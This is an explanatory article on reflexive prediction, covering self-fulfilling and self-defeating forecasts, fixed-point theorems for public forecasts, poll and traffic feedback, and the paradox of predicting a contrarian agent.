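# Reflexive Prediction: Forecasting When the Forecast Changes the Outcome

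## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A reflexive forecast affects the outcome it predicts, because the forecaster or other people react to it. Forecasts of prices, elections, bank failures and exam results are often reflexive, while forecasts of eclipses are not. A forecast is self-fulfilling if the reaction makes it come true, and self-defeating if the reaction makes it false. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether reflexive forecasts can be accurate.

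The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction is the fictional Last National Bank in the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932 the bank is sound and holds much of its money in liquid form, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and because no bank can pay everyone at once, the rumour comes true. The philosopher Roger Buck (1963) gave an example of a self-defeating prediction, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, still treats as the classic illustration. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

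Unlike Merton's bank, sound banks in the real world have seldom failed because of a rumour. In *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner used old newspapers to trace runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. A bank that suffered a run had a 38 percent chance of failing, compared with 0.85 percent for any bank in a given year. After a run, the figure was 63 percent for the weakest tenth of banks and essentially zero for the strongest tenth. The strong banks borrowed from other banks, displayed their cash, or suspended withdrawals until the panic passed. So a rumour could cause a run on a sound bank, and sometimes did, without ruining it. A forecast that a bank will suffer a run is therefore easier to fulfil than a forecast that it will fail.

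### Two routes from forecast to outcome

In both stories, the people the forecast is about hear it and change what they do. A forecast can also change the outcome without their hearing it, when the forecaster or someone the forecaster advises acts on it. Schools are the best-studied example. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews experiments in which researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils later outscored the rest on IQ tests by about a third of a standard deviation, which puts 63 percent of them above the other group's median. A teacher who expects much of a child sets harder work, and the child learns more from it whether or not the child knows why. A child who does know may also try harder, so both routes can operate at once. These experiments show that the effect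 can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does, since Biggs also reports that teachers' real expectations are usually accurate.

The second route matters because secrecy is the obvious way to prevent reflexivity. A forecast is public if its subjects know of it, and private if they neither know of it nor can infer it. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) recounts a story about the Harvard Economic Service, which sold business forecasts by subscription. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant there saw signs of a sharp downturn in the service's charts. The professor W. L. Crum saw no other cause for alarm and feared that a gloomy report from such an influential source would itself do harm, so he kept the finding out of print. Fair and colleagues found only mild support for the story in the service's data. Still, it illustrates a private forecast,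 since businessmen who never saw the assistant's conclusion could not react to it.

A forecast is hard to keep secret once anyone acts on it. The philosopher Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives the example of a school that places a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers. The school hasn't announced a forecast, but a child who knows what the group is for can work it out. Even if the child never does, the slower lessons still affect the child's reading. Harel adds that publishing a theory can be enough to reveal its predictions, because people may deduce them.

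### Reaction functions, fixed points and calibration

Suppose that for each extra dollar a bushel wheat growers expect, they plant enough more wheat to lower the price by fifty cents. The reaction function R(P) gives the outcome when people react to a forecast P. For these growers, let R(P) = 9 − P/2, in dollars. With no published forecast, they expect last year's price of $8, plant heavily and get $5. An economist who privately forecast $5 would be right. But if the economist publishes that forecast, the growers plant less and the price is $6.50. If the economist allows for this and publishes $6.50 instead, the price is $5.75.

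There is, however, a forecast that survives. If the economist publishes $6, the growers plant for $6 and get $6. Such a forecast, with R(P) = P, is a fixed point: it is right after everyone has reacted to it. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, it lies where the reaction curve crosses the 45-degree line. (The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that under fairly general conditions at least one exists.)

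Wheat has negative feedback, meaning that a higher forecast lowers the outcome. A bank run has positive feedback, since people withdraw more when they expect more withdrawals, and this can allow several fixed points. If a bank's 1,000 depositors expect 20 withdrawals, only the 20 who need cash withdraw, but if they expect 900, then 900 withdraw. A forecaster could be right with either number, and the one they published would determine whether the run happened.

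Positive feedback differs from self-fulfilment, because a forecast can push the outcome up and become false as a result. Suppose a forecast of 50 withdrawals would have been correct if kept private, but publishing it frightens depositors into making 200.

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single event seldom shows whether a probability was right. The usual test is calibration: events given probability p should happen in a share p of cases. An analyst who gives each of 100 banks a 10 percent chance of failing this year is calibrated if about ten fail. But if the analyst publishes the list and depositors' reactions raise the number of failures to thirty, the same forecasts are badly calibrated. If the analyst had instead published 30 percent for each bank and thirty had then failed, the forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, even though publishing them helped cause twenty of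 the failures.

### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, made the pessimistic case in his 1928 book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*. He wrote it during a stay at Harvard, and the same Harvard Economic Service was one of his targets. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, describes him as making several arguments against forecasting and contradicting himself. Morgenstern held that economic data were too few and too mixed for statistical inference, and that the laws behind the business cycle were too loose to predict from. His third argument, the one that lasted, was that consumers anticipate what an economist predicts and their reactions make the prediction false, whereas an astronomer's prediction doesn't affect the stars.

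Morgenstern thought that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, recounts Morgenstern's comparison to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, in an endless chain of guesses.

This claim does not hold in general, because $6 is a correct forecast in the wheat example. Morgenstern is right about $5 and $6.50, and an economist who corrects one step at a time may go on correcting forever. The comparison with Holmes also adds a motive that the growers lack. Holmes wants Moriarty's prediction to be wrong, whereas the growers want a good price and do not care whether the economist is right. Forecasting is much harder when people are trying to defeat the forecast than when they are only using it.

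Merton's 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" gave the subject its popular name and left the self-defeating kind, the "suicidal prophecy", to a footnote. He used the bank as a parable but was mainly interested in race, and the example he worked out most fully follows the second route. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. The workers did not have to believe this prediction, or even hear it, for it to come true. Shut out of the unions and of most jobs, thousands of them took the work that employers offered during strikes, which the unionists then cited as proof. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared where unions did admit Black workers.

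Karl Popper called the phenomenon the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose efforts to escape an oracle's prophecy led him to kill his father. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), quoted in Lowe's *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (2018), Popper defined it as the influence of a prediction on the predicted event or, more generally, of a piece of information on the situation it refers to. The definition covers influence of any size, whether it helps bring about the predicted event or prevent it. He worried that the effect might make objective or precise prediction about society impossible.

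### What counts as reflexive

Philosophers of science then spent some years on a tighter definition. Buck, in the 1963 paper with the wheat growers, set four conditions:

1. The prediction would have had the opposite truth value if its status, public or private, had been different.
2. That status was necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
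4. Something about its publication, or what came of it, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

A railway timetable helps explain the last condition. It predicts departures, and trains leave on time partly because the staff have read it, but publishing a timetable is normal and nobody finds its accuracy suspicious.

Ten years later the philosopher Romanos removed beliefs from the definition. He called a prediction reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false, and for decades that was the accepted definition. Kopec took "causal factor" to mean that publication is sufficient to bring the result about, and showed that the definition then fails if chance plays even a small part. In one example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among those who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all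 ten coins fall for Jones, which has a chance of one in 1,024. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith needs all ten coins, so Jones's chance has risen to 1,023 in 1,024. The prediction still does not count as reflexive, because announcing it did not guarantee the result. Kopec proposed that a prediction is reflexive, at least weakly, if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event, which makes reflexivity a matter of degree.

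Lowe thinks that even this misses the clearest cases. In experiments that Marwell and Ames published in 1981, people chose how much of their own resources to give to a common good. A strong version of economic theory predicts that they will give nothing. Most groups gave 40 to 60 percent, but graduate students of economics gave about 20. Researchers still dispute whether economics teaches selfishness or attracts selfish people. Suppose, though, that hearing the prediction does cut giving from 50 percent to 20. The prediction of zero is still false, and the chance of exactly zero has hardly changed, so Kopec's measure shows almost no effect. Lowe's objection seems right, because what matters is how far the outcome moves. A reaction function records this directly, with R(0) equal to 20 where the outcome would otherwise have been 50.

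Harel argues that the accepted definition of reflexive prediction is too broad. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear next year. The number is too high, but editors find the prediction amusing and run stories about it, and the extra stories make it true. The editors neither believed nor disbelieved the prediction, and they may not have understood it. Harel considers this an accident of publicity and thinks the phenomenon worth studying is people acting on their belief in what a prediction says. He therefore defines a theory as self-defeating if its predictions are true until some agents come to believe the next one, and their belief explains a reaction that is enough to make that prediction false.

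He counts it as an advantage that scientists can check what happened before and after a forecast was published, whereas they can never observe what would have happened had it stayed private. The advantage is only partial, because wheat prices change from year to year for many reasons. To show that the growers' reaction falsified the prediction, one still has to judge what the price would have been without that reaction. Requiring people to believe the forecast is also too strict. As Biggs points out, a depositor who doubts a rumour has good reason to withdraw anyway, since withdrawing costs little and waiting could mean losing the whole deposit. It is better to combine Harel's focus on reactions to a forecast's content with Kopec's view that reflexivity comes in degrees, and to ask how far the reaction shifts the outcome.

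The dispute matters in practice because reflexive forecasts interfere with testing theories. If publishing a prediction is certain to make it come true, its success is no evidence for the theory behind it. When publication influences the outcome without guaranteeing it, the effect on the evidence varies. Kopec imagines three voters who toss coins, and an analyst who predicts that X will win based on the hypothesis that one of them will vote for X. If the prediction is unpublished, a win for X is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Depending on how the voters react to an announcement, that ratio can fall to 2, rise to 4, or drop to 3/4. At 3/4, a successful prediction is evidence against the hypothesis.

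### Whether reflexivity sets social science apart

Merton held that self-fulfilling prophecy is peculiar to human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed in 1956. In his example, a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits. He asked how this differs in principle from the case of the economist and the wheat growers. Buck replied that the growers act on beliefs, while the missile follows instructions. *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) praised Buck's account of the social sciences but maintained Grünbaum's objection to Merton. Buck concluded that they were politely talking past each other, and he was right, because his definition mentions social actors and so excludes the missile from the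 start.

Harel argues that reflexivity extends beyond the social sciences, since people can react to a prediction from any science. His real-world example is the snow leopard, which zoologists once expected to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list. He also imagines an asteroid on course for Earth and an engineer who reads the forecast and invents a way to stop it. This undercuts Merton's comet example, because it suggests that the comet keeps its orbit only because no one is able and willing to move it.

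Harel thinks that reflexivity requires agents, which act on beliefs to reach goals, but that they need not be human. In his view, humans are the only agents known so far, but he sees no reason in principle why advanced AI systems could not be agents too. If they can, they may make forecasts or be the subject of them. The largest case would be an AI order, a hypothetical lasting government in which advanced AI does most of the forecasting, deciding and enforcing. The reactions of strategic humans or rival AI systems might seriously limit what such a government could foresee and control, or it might be able to work around most of them.

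## When a published forecast can still come true

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern with a proof. If an economist can forecast an outcome correctly in private, then under two conditions there is also a forecast that would come true if published. The outcome must be bounded, with a lowest and a highest possible value, and the reaction function R must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. In the same year the political scientist Herbert Simon applied the idea to election polls.

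Suppose the wheat growers react slightly more strongly than before, so that the price is R(P) = 10 − 0.6P dollars a bushel when they expect P. Without a published forecast, they expect $5 this year, so the correct private forecast is $7. If the economist publishes $7 and every grower believes it, the price is only $5.80. The fixed point is the price P with P = 10 − 0.6P, which is 10/1.6, or $6.25.

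### The proof

The algebra is easy because this R is a straight line, but the theorem covers curves of any shape. If the price always stays between $0 and $10, we can draw a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting price up the side, both running from 0 to 10. The square's diagonal is the 45-degree line.

The reaction curve starts on the left edge of the square, on or above the diagonal, because a forecast of $0 must lead to some price between $0 and $10. For the same reason, it ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal. In *Performative Prediction*, the machine-learning researchers Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) ask the reader to draw such a curve with a pencil. The pencil can't get from one edge to the other without touching the diagonal unless it leaves the square or lifts off the paper, and neither can happen because the curve is bounded and continuous.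 In the wheat example, the curve falls from $10 on the left edge to $4 on the right and meets the diagonal at $6.25.

For a single price, this is the intermediate value theorem. Forecasting several things at once, such as the prices of wheat, corn and bread, requires L. E. J. Brouwer's more general fixed-point theorem. It implies that if a continuous rule sends every point of a box to a point in the same box, at least one point stays where it is. Here each point is a set of forecasts, and the rule sends it to the outcomes that follow from publishing them. If a point stays where it is, all its forecasts come true.

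Buck took the theorem to mean that an economist could correct a forecast again and again until the corrections died away. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake. Under the theorem, some forecast would come true if published, whether or not repeated corrections would lead to it.

### What the forecaster has to know

A proof that some forecast comes true doesn't show which one. The economist has to know R to find $6.25. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that anyone capable of a private forecast already had this knowledge. In a passage that Harel quotes, they argue that a private forecaster must know how people form expectations from the information they get and how they act on those expectations, and a published forecast is one more piece of information.

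This is true of an economist who works from a model of how growers behave, but not of one who has only noticed that wheat sold for about $7 in each of the past five years. The second economist can correctly forecast $7 in private without knowing what growers would do if they expected a different price. A public forecaster needs to know the reaction curve around the place where it meets the diagonal, rather than the single point that is enough for a private forecast.

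Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the curve also depends on how many people believe the forecast. Suppose half the growers believe it and the other half still expect $5. Publishing $6.25 then leads to a price of about $6.63, and the forecast that comes true is $6.54. If nobody believes the economist, the forecast that comes true is $7, the same as the private forecast. The correct forecast therefore depends on the level of trust, which can change after every harvest.

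When the forecaster is unsure how people will react, the most accurate forecast may be biased. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) reaches this result for forecasts that feed into policy, and the reasoning carries over to wheat. Suppose either all the growers will believe the economist or none will, with equal probability. A forecast of $6.54 is right on average. But the further the forecast is from the $5 that growers already expect, the more the price depends on whether they believe it. A slightly lower forecast reduces that uncertainty. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is about $6.46, which is below the average price of $6.56 that follows it.

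Harel points to a more basic obstacle, which is that people sometimes react to a forecast by inventing something that no earlier data could have revealed, as an engineer might after hearing that an asteroid is coming. Following the economist Bruno Frey, he concludes that R is then undefined and that a correct forecast is always impossible. This seems too strong for probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster who can't describe an invention may still know roughly how often a given kind of warning leads to one, and could be well calibrated over many such warnings. Harel also grants that people invent things without being prompted by a forecast, which can make private forecasts wrong too.

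Grunberg and Modigliani did not claim to have shown that social events are predictable. In their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) reprints at length in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, they wrote that their argument does not address whether private prediction is possible. They thought the main difficulties lay in private prediction. The examples above suggest that publishing a forecast adds another difficulty, because the forecaster must know how people would behave under expectations they may never have held.

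### When the reaction jumps

Most critics of the theorem have attacked its assumption that R is continuous. Harel collects three of their objections and concludes that correct public forecasts may be impossible in many cases. Some of these objections are much more serious than others.

Aubert (1982) pointed out that electorates are finite, so the outcome moves in steps. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 50 or 60 percent of the vote but never 55. As a result, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a candidate gets six votes if the forecast is five or fewer, and five votes if it is six or more. The best forecast then misses by one vote, which is ten percentage points in this town but a hundred-thousandth of a point in an electorate of ten million. The objection is correct but matters very little in practice, provided that voters change their minds at different forecasts and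 each step is small.

Øfsti and Østerberg (1982) noted that people round the numbers they hear. A voter treats 42.8752 percent as 43, and so reacts the same way to any forecast that rounds to 43. Suppose the wheat growers round every forecast to the nearest dollar. If the economist publishes $6.25, they act on $6 and the price is $6.40. If the economist publishes $6.40 instead, they still act on $6, so the price is again $6.40 and the forecast is exactly right.

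Rounding can still leave no forecast that comes true. If R(P) were 10.4 − 0.6P, growers who heard $6 would produce a price of $6.80, which rounds to $7, and growers who heard $7 would produce a price of $6.20, which rounds to $6. The best forecast would miss by 30 cents. Finer rounding shrinks the miss. If growers rounded to the nearest ten cents, the best forecast would be within three cents.

Simon's use of continuity led to a public argument in 1998. The cosmologist John Barrow had dismissed Simon's proof in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf, reviewing the book in *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998), answered that Simon only wanted to show that a poll can be both public and accurate without contradiction. Barrow replied that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete choices such as votes. He was right about the proof, but an error of one vote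 doesn't support the claim Simon was attacking, that publishing a poll must make it wrong.

The third objection may be more serious. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, observed that shops charge $39.99 rather than $40, presumably because many customers refuse to pay $40. If so, purchases drop suddenly at that price. He suggested that the theorem might not describe any real situation.

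Purchases can drop suddenly without a sudden change in the market price. Suppose customers would buy 1,000 lamps at $39.99 but only 700 at $40. If manufacturers react to a price forecast by making any number of lamps between 700 and 1,000, the market price settles just below $40. Because the price stays level over that range, a forecast of it can still come true.

The jump does matter if the forecast is about sales and one seller reacts to it. Suppose a shop charges $40 and sells 700 lamps when an analyst predicts sales above 850, and otherwise charges $39.99 and sells 1,000. Every forecast then misses by at least 150 lamps, and more precision would not help.

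Elections can have jumps like this too. In some countries a party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, and supporters of a larger ally may lend it their votes if polls show it falling short. If the party gets 6 percent after a forecast below 5, and 4 percent after any other forecast, every forecast will be off by at least one point. But if some of the ally's supporters worry more than others, some will lend their votes when the forecast is 4.5 percent and others only when it is 3. The result then changes in smaller steps, and a forecast can be nearly correct.

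Only a downward jump in the reaction curve can rule out a correct forecast. Suppose that, at the bank with 1,000 depositors, the 980 who don't need cash withdraw their money only if they expect more than 300 withdrawals. R then jumps from 20 to 1,000 when the forecast passes 300, and a forecast of either 20 or 1,000 comes true. A curve that never touches the diagonal must start above it and end below it, so it must jump down across it. This requires negative feedback in which one powerful actor, or many people at once, change their behavior at the same forecast figure. A person who wants to prove a forecast wrong creates such a jump on purpose. Continuity is therefore sufficient for a correct forecast to exist but not necessary, as Grunberg and Modigliani said.

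Forecasts that have to be statistically correct face a different limit. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 question to a whole market economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani had said that the conditions of their theorem normally hold in the real world. Jordan's result makes that claim harder to accept when forecasters draw on a lot of information, as most do.

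### Hermits and trackers

Grunberg and Modigliani assume that the forecaster knows how far people will believe a forecast. Palacio-Vera drops this assumption and lets people learn from their mistakes instead. In his model, everyone chooses between two options, such as two routes to work. People he calls "hermits", such as drivers avoiding traffic, do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, while "trackers", such as worried depositors, do the same as the others. Each person has a tipping point, the share of others that would make them switch. After each round, people move their expectations partway towards what happened.

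Hermits produce negative feedback. If they correct only part of their last error, the swings shrink and the group settles at a level that depends on their tipping points, not their initial expectations. If they correct the whole error every time, they swing back and forth forever, unless they all believe a correct forecast at the start. Groups that mix hermits and trackers also settle, and when the two are equally numerous, their reactions cancel out and the group settles after one round.

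The wheat price settles in a similar way. If growers always expect last year's price, then prices after the first $7 harvest are $5.80, $6.52 and $6.09, and they converge on $6.25. An economist who says that the price will settle at $6.25 will be right in the end, even if no grower believes it. The price at the next harvest may still be different, and the forecast fails if the resting point moves before the market reaches it. Palacio-Vera's requirements for a correct forecast, which he calls stringent, include a single resting point that withstands shocks and does not move too soon.

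Trackers are easier to forecast in public than in private. If everyone is a tracker, Palacio-Vera's assumptions put the reaction curve on the diagonal, so whatever people expect happens. Any published forecast therefore comes true if everyone believes it. A private forecaster does badly because expectations can shift suddenly and nothing pulls them back.

A published forecast can fail when people only partly believe it. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster publishes 7/8 as the share of people who will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever is published. The actual share is then 7/16, so the public forecast is false even though the forecaster privately knew the right number. A forecast of zero would come true here, as the 1954 theorem requires, although Palacio-Vera concludes that no public forecast can be correct.

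The picture of the square shows why trackers allow several correct forecasts and hermits only one. Under negative feedback the reaction curve falls while the diagonal rises, so they can meet only once. Under positive feedback both rise, and the curve may run along the diagonal or cross it several times. But if each extra withdrawal that people expect causes less than one extra withdrawal, there is still only one correct forecast. There can be several only if, over some range of forecasts, the outcome changes by at least as much as the forecast does.

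### Polls and voters

A published poll can draw votes to the candidate who is ahead, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect, or to the one behind, which they call an underdog effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness, so one electorate could show both.

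Recent experiments mostly find the bandwagon effect. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* tested for both bandwagon and underdog effects in a survey experiment and found that voters who learned that a party was gaining in the polls were more likely to vote for it, whatever the party's size. It also found some evidence that parties losing ground lost further support, but no evidence of an underdog effect. In an experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind. Those who often discussed their vote with other people were especially sensitive to the polls.

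A poll can also affect whether people vote at all. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning, which look much more decisive than forecasts of vote share. For example, if a candidate is expected to get 52 percent of the vote and such estimates typically err by two points, the chance of winning is about 84 percent. The experiments found that chance-of-winning forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and lowered turnout. If the leading candidate's supporters are the ones who stay home, publishing a high chance of winning makes winning less likely, which is negative feedback.

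Survey experiments measure what people say right after reading one poll. Voters see many polls along with everything else in a campaign, so the effect on an actual result may be much smaller. A review of the early research, which Rochberg reported on in 1967, found no evidence that publishing polls had a large net effect on election results. It found some evidence of several small effects, and widespread dissatisfaction with the quality of the experiments.

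If voters react only slightly to a poll, their reaction barely affects its accuracy. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent if no poll appeared and voters assumed an even race, and suppose each point that a published poll adds to her expected share wins her a tenth of a point. If the pollster publishes 52, she gets 52.2. The forecast that would come true if published is about 52.22. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so sampling error would hide this difference. If the reaction were ten times as strong, each extra point in the poll would win her a full point, and she would finish two points above the forecast until the outcome reached its upper limit.

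Even a weak voter reaction to a forecast can decide a very close two-candidate race. If a candidate would otherwise get 49.95 percent of the vote, a published forecast of 51 percent could raise her share to 50.05 percent. The forecast would overstate her share but correctly predict her win, which would happen only because the pollster published it.

### Traffic forecasts that allow for the drivers

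Traffic forecasts are an everyday case of negative feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how drivers switch to a route when a service predicts light traffic on it, which makes the traffic heavier. A useful forecast has to give the travel times drivers will find after reacting to it. Transport engineers call this anticipatory route guidance.

Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. Without a forecast, the drivers split evenly, so A takes 30 minutes and B takes 40. For each minute that a forecast shows A to be faster, 50 drivers switch from B to A. If a traffic service announces 30 and 40 minutes, 500 drivers switch and both roads take 35. If it then announces 35 for both, nobody switches, and the times go back to 30 and 40. A service that always announced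 the times that followed its last forecast would alternate between these two forecasts forever.

The forecast that comes true is 32.5 minutes for A and 37.5 for B. The five-minute gap moves 250 drivers, leaving 2,250 on A and 1,750 on B, and the roads then take exactly the announced times. This illustrates Grunberg and Modigliani's reply to Buck, since a correct forecast exists even though step-by-step correction never reaches it. DynaMIT, a system MIT researchers began developing in the 1990s, simulates how drivers would respond to an announcement and adjusts the announcement until it matches the simulated traffic.

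Such a system depends on a good estimate of how many drivers will follow its advice. Suppose that 100 drivers switch roads for each minute of difference between the announced times, twice the estimate of 50. Announcing 32.5 and 37.5 minutes then moves 500 drivers, both roads take 35 minutes, and the forecast is off by two and a half minutes on each. If the service ignored the reaction and announced 30 and 40, 1,000 drivers would switch, the roads would take 40 and 30, and the forecast would be off by ten minutes on each. In this example, even an estimate of half the true value gives a more accurate forecast than ignoring the reaction.

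## Forecasting someone who wants to prove the forecast wrong

A contrarian agent learns the forecast of its own action and then acts to falsify it, whereas drivers who change roads after a traffic forecast only want a quick journey. No forecast published to a contrarian agent can be right, however much the forecaster knows. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and since the 1960s they have disagreed about what it implies for forecasting, physics and free will.

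Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds in a forecast of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. Building it takes little more than two crossed wires, and it needs neither beliefs nor free will. If the universe is deterministic, its laws and its past settle everything that happens later. A predictor in that universe that knew the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past moment, and could calculate without limit, should therefore know which light will come on. But whichever colour it feeds in, the other light comes on.

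Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the puzzle in algebra. Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green. The forecast P is right if it equals the action A, but the box makes A equal to not-P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible. In terms of the reaction function, R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0, so there is no fixed point. If someone uncrossed the wires, R(0) would be 0 and R(1) would be 1, and every forecast would come true.

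The light is still predictable. Suppose the predictor's rule is to feed in 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The box will then flash green, and anyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand. If the predictor wrote "green" on a slip of paper and left it in a drawer, the slip would be right, because the box reacts only to the forecast it receives.

### Scriven and the forecast nobody announces

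The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that keeping a forecast secret would not always help, because people can sometimes work it out for themselves. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) began with such cases. An insurance agent who turns down a bad driver announces no forecast, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

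Scriven then imagined someone who wants above all to be unpredictable, has the same information as the forecaster, and can work out everything that follows from it before having to choose. Suppose the information implies that this person will order tea. The person draws the same conclusion, realises that the forecaster expects tea, and orders coffee. So the information implied either something false or nothing about the drink. Either way, the forecaster can't derive a correct forecast from it, even if the forecast is kept secret.

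One objection is that if the forecaster knew everything, the person would have to order the tea. Scriven answered with an experiment. A forecaster who knows very little guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is below one in a thousand, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one forecast that an all-knowing forecaster would have made. The experiment shows that a person can defy an announced forecast, but not that a person can always work out an unannounced one.

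*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by Lewis and Richardson, points out that Scriven tacitly assumed the forecaster and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. But to predict what the contrarian will do, the forecaster has to work through the contrarian's calculations, and the contrarian has to work through the forecaster's. Suppose each needs one step more than the other performs, so they cannot both finish. If the forecaster can do 1,000 steps and the contrarian 900, only the forecaster finishes, and the secret forecast is right. If the numbers are reversed, the forecaster runs out of time and has to guess.

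Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that the real requirements are any more compatible. They granted that for any forecaster there could be a contrarian whom that forecaster can't predict. But Scriven needed to prove that a single contrarian could defeat every possible forecaster, and his proof doesn't show this. Giving the contrarian unlimited time doesn't fix the proof, because a forecaster with unlimited time would then calculate forever alongside the contrarian.

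Rummens and Cuypers replied that speed doesn't matter if the forecaster must deliver the forecast at a fixed time before the action. This is true when the forecast reaches its subject, as with the box. For secret forecasts, they preserve the paradox by assuming that the contrarian calculates faster, which concedes Lewis and Richardson's point that speed matters. Someone with more information or computing power than a contrarian can therefore secretly forecast what the contrarian will do.

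Scriven acknowledged that a contrarian may be mistaken about what the forecaster knows. He added that a forecaster with secret and effective information about someone should save it until a large gain is at stake, because acting on a forecast tends to reveal it.

People who can't reproduce the forecast can still protect themselves by choosing at random. With n options, the forecaster is then right one time in n. In Scriven's Cold War example, the United States has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack on a city if it concentrates its defences there. If the Soviet Union picks one of two cities at random, the defence succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. Adding three more cities cuts this to 15 percent, though the extra ones may be smaller.

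Having more options also helps a contrarian who faces several forecasters. A contrarian with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different announced forecasts. If the only options are left and right, and one forecaster announces "left" while another announces "right", one of them must be correct, although neither has good reason to be confident.

### The same trick in computing

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes how closely the proof resembles the paradox. Suppose a programmer claims to have written a perfect checker. Someone else can write a program that gives the checker its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program,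 and the same method works against any other checker.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The argument uses a table with a row for each checker, a column for each program, and the checker's verdict on the program in each cell. Someone can write the first program to do the opposite of the first checker's verdict on it, the second program to do the opposite of the second checker's verdict, and so on down the diagonal. Every checker then fails on at least one program. But for every program, some checker is right about it, even if only by giving the same answer about every program. Lewis and Richardson reached a similar conclusion about people, that every forecaster has a contrarian who can prove them wrong, but no single contrarian can do this to every forecaster.

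The red and green box goes further than Turing's result in one respect, because it takes the forecast as its input and so falsifies the forecast of every predictor that has to enter one. It is weaker in another respect. Turing's result holds however secretly the checker works, because a checker is a fixed program that anyone with a copy can run. The box has no copy of the predictor, so it has to be given the forecast.

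Scriven preferred a comparison with Kurt Gödel's proof that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. If that statement is added to the system as an axiom, the new system has another such statement. Scriven thought new knowledge about a person similarly makes new forecasts possible, but some of the person's choices become unpredictable again once the person has that knowledge too. The comparison holds only if contrarians keep learning what others learn about them.

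### Determinism and free will

Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply predictability, even in principle. He thought that scientists could still explain a contrarian's choice exactly after the event, and that determinism means no more than this. Rummens and Cuypers agree that determinism survives but think he failed to distinguish two kinds of prediction. An external predictor, outside the universe, could foresee both the false forecast and the light that follows it, because its own forecast is not an event in the universe and nothing there can react to it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, and its forecast is one of the causes of what happens next.

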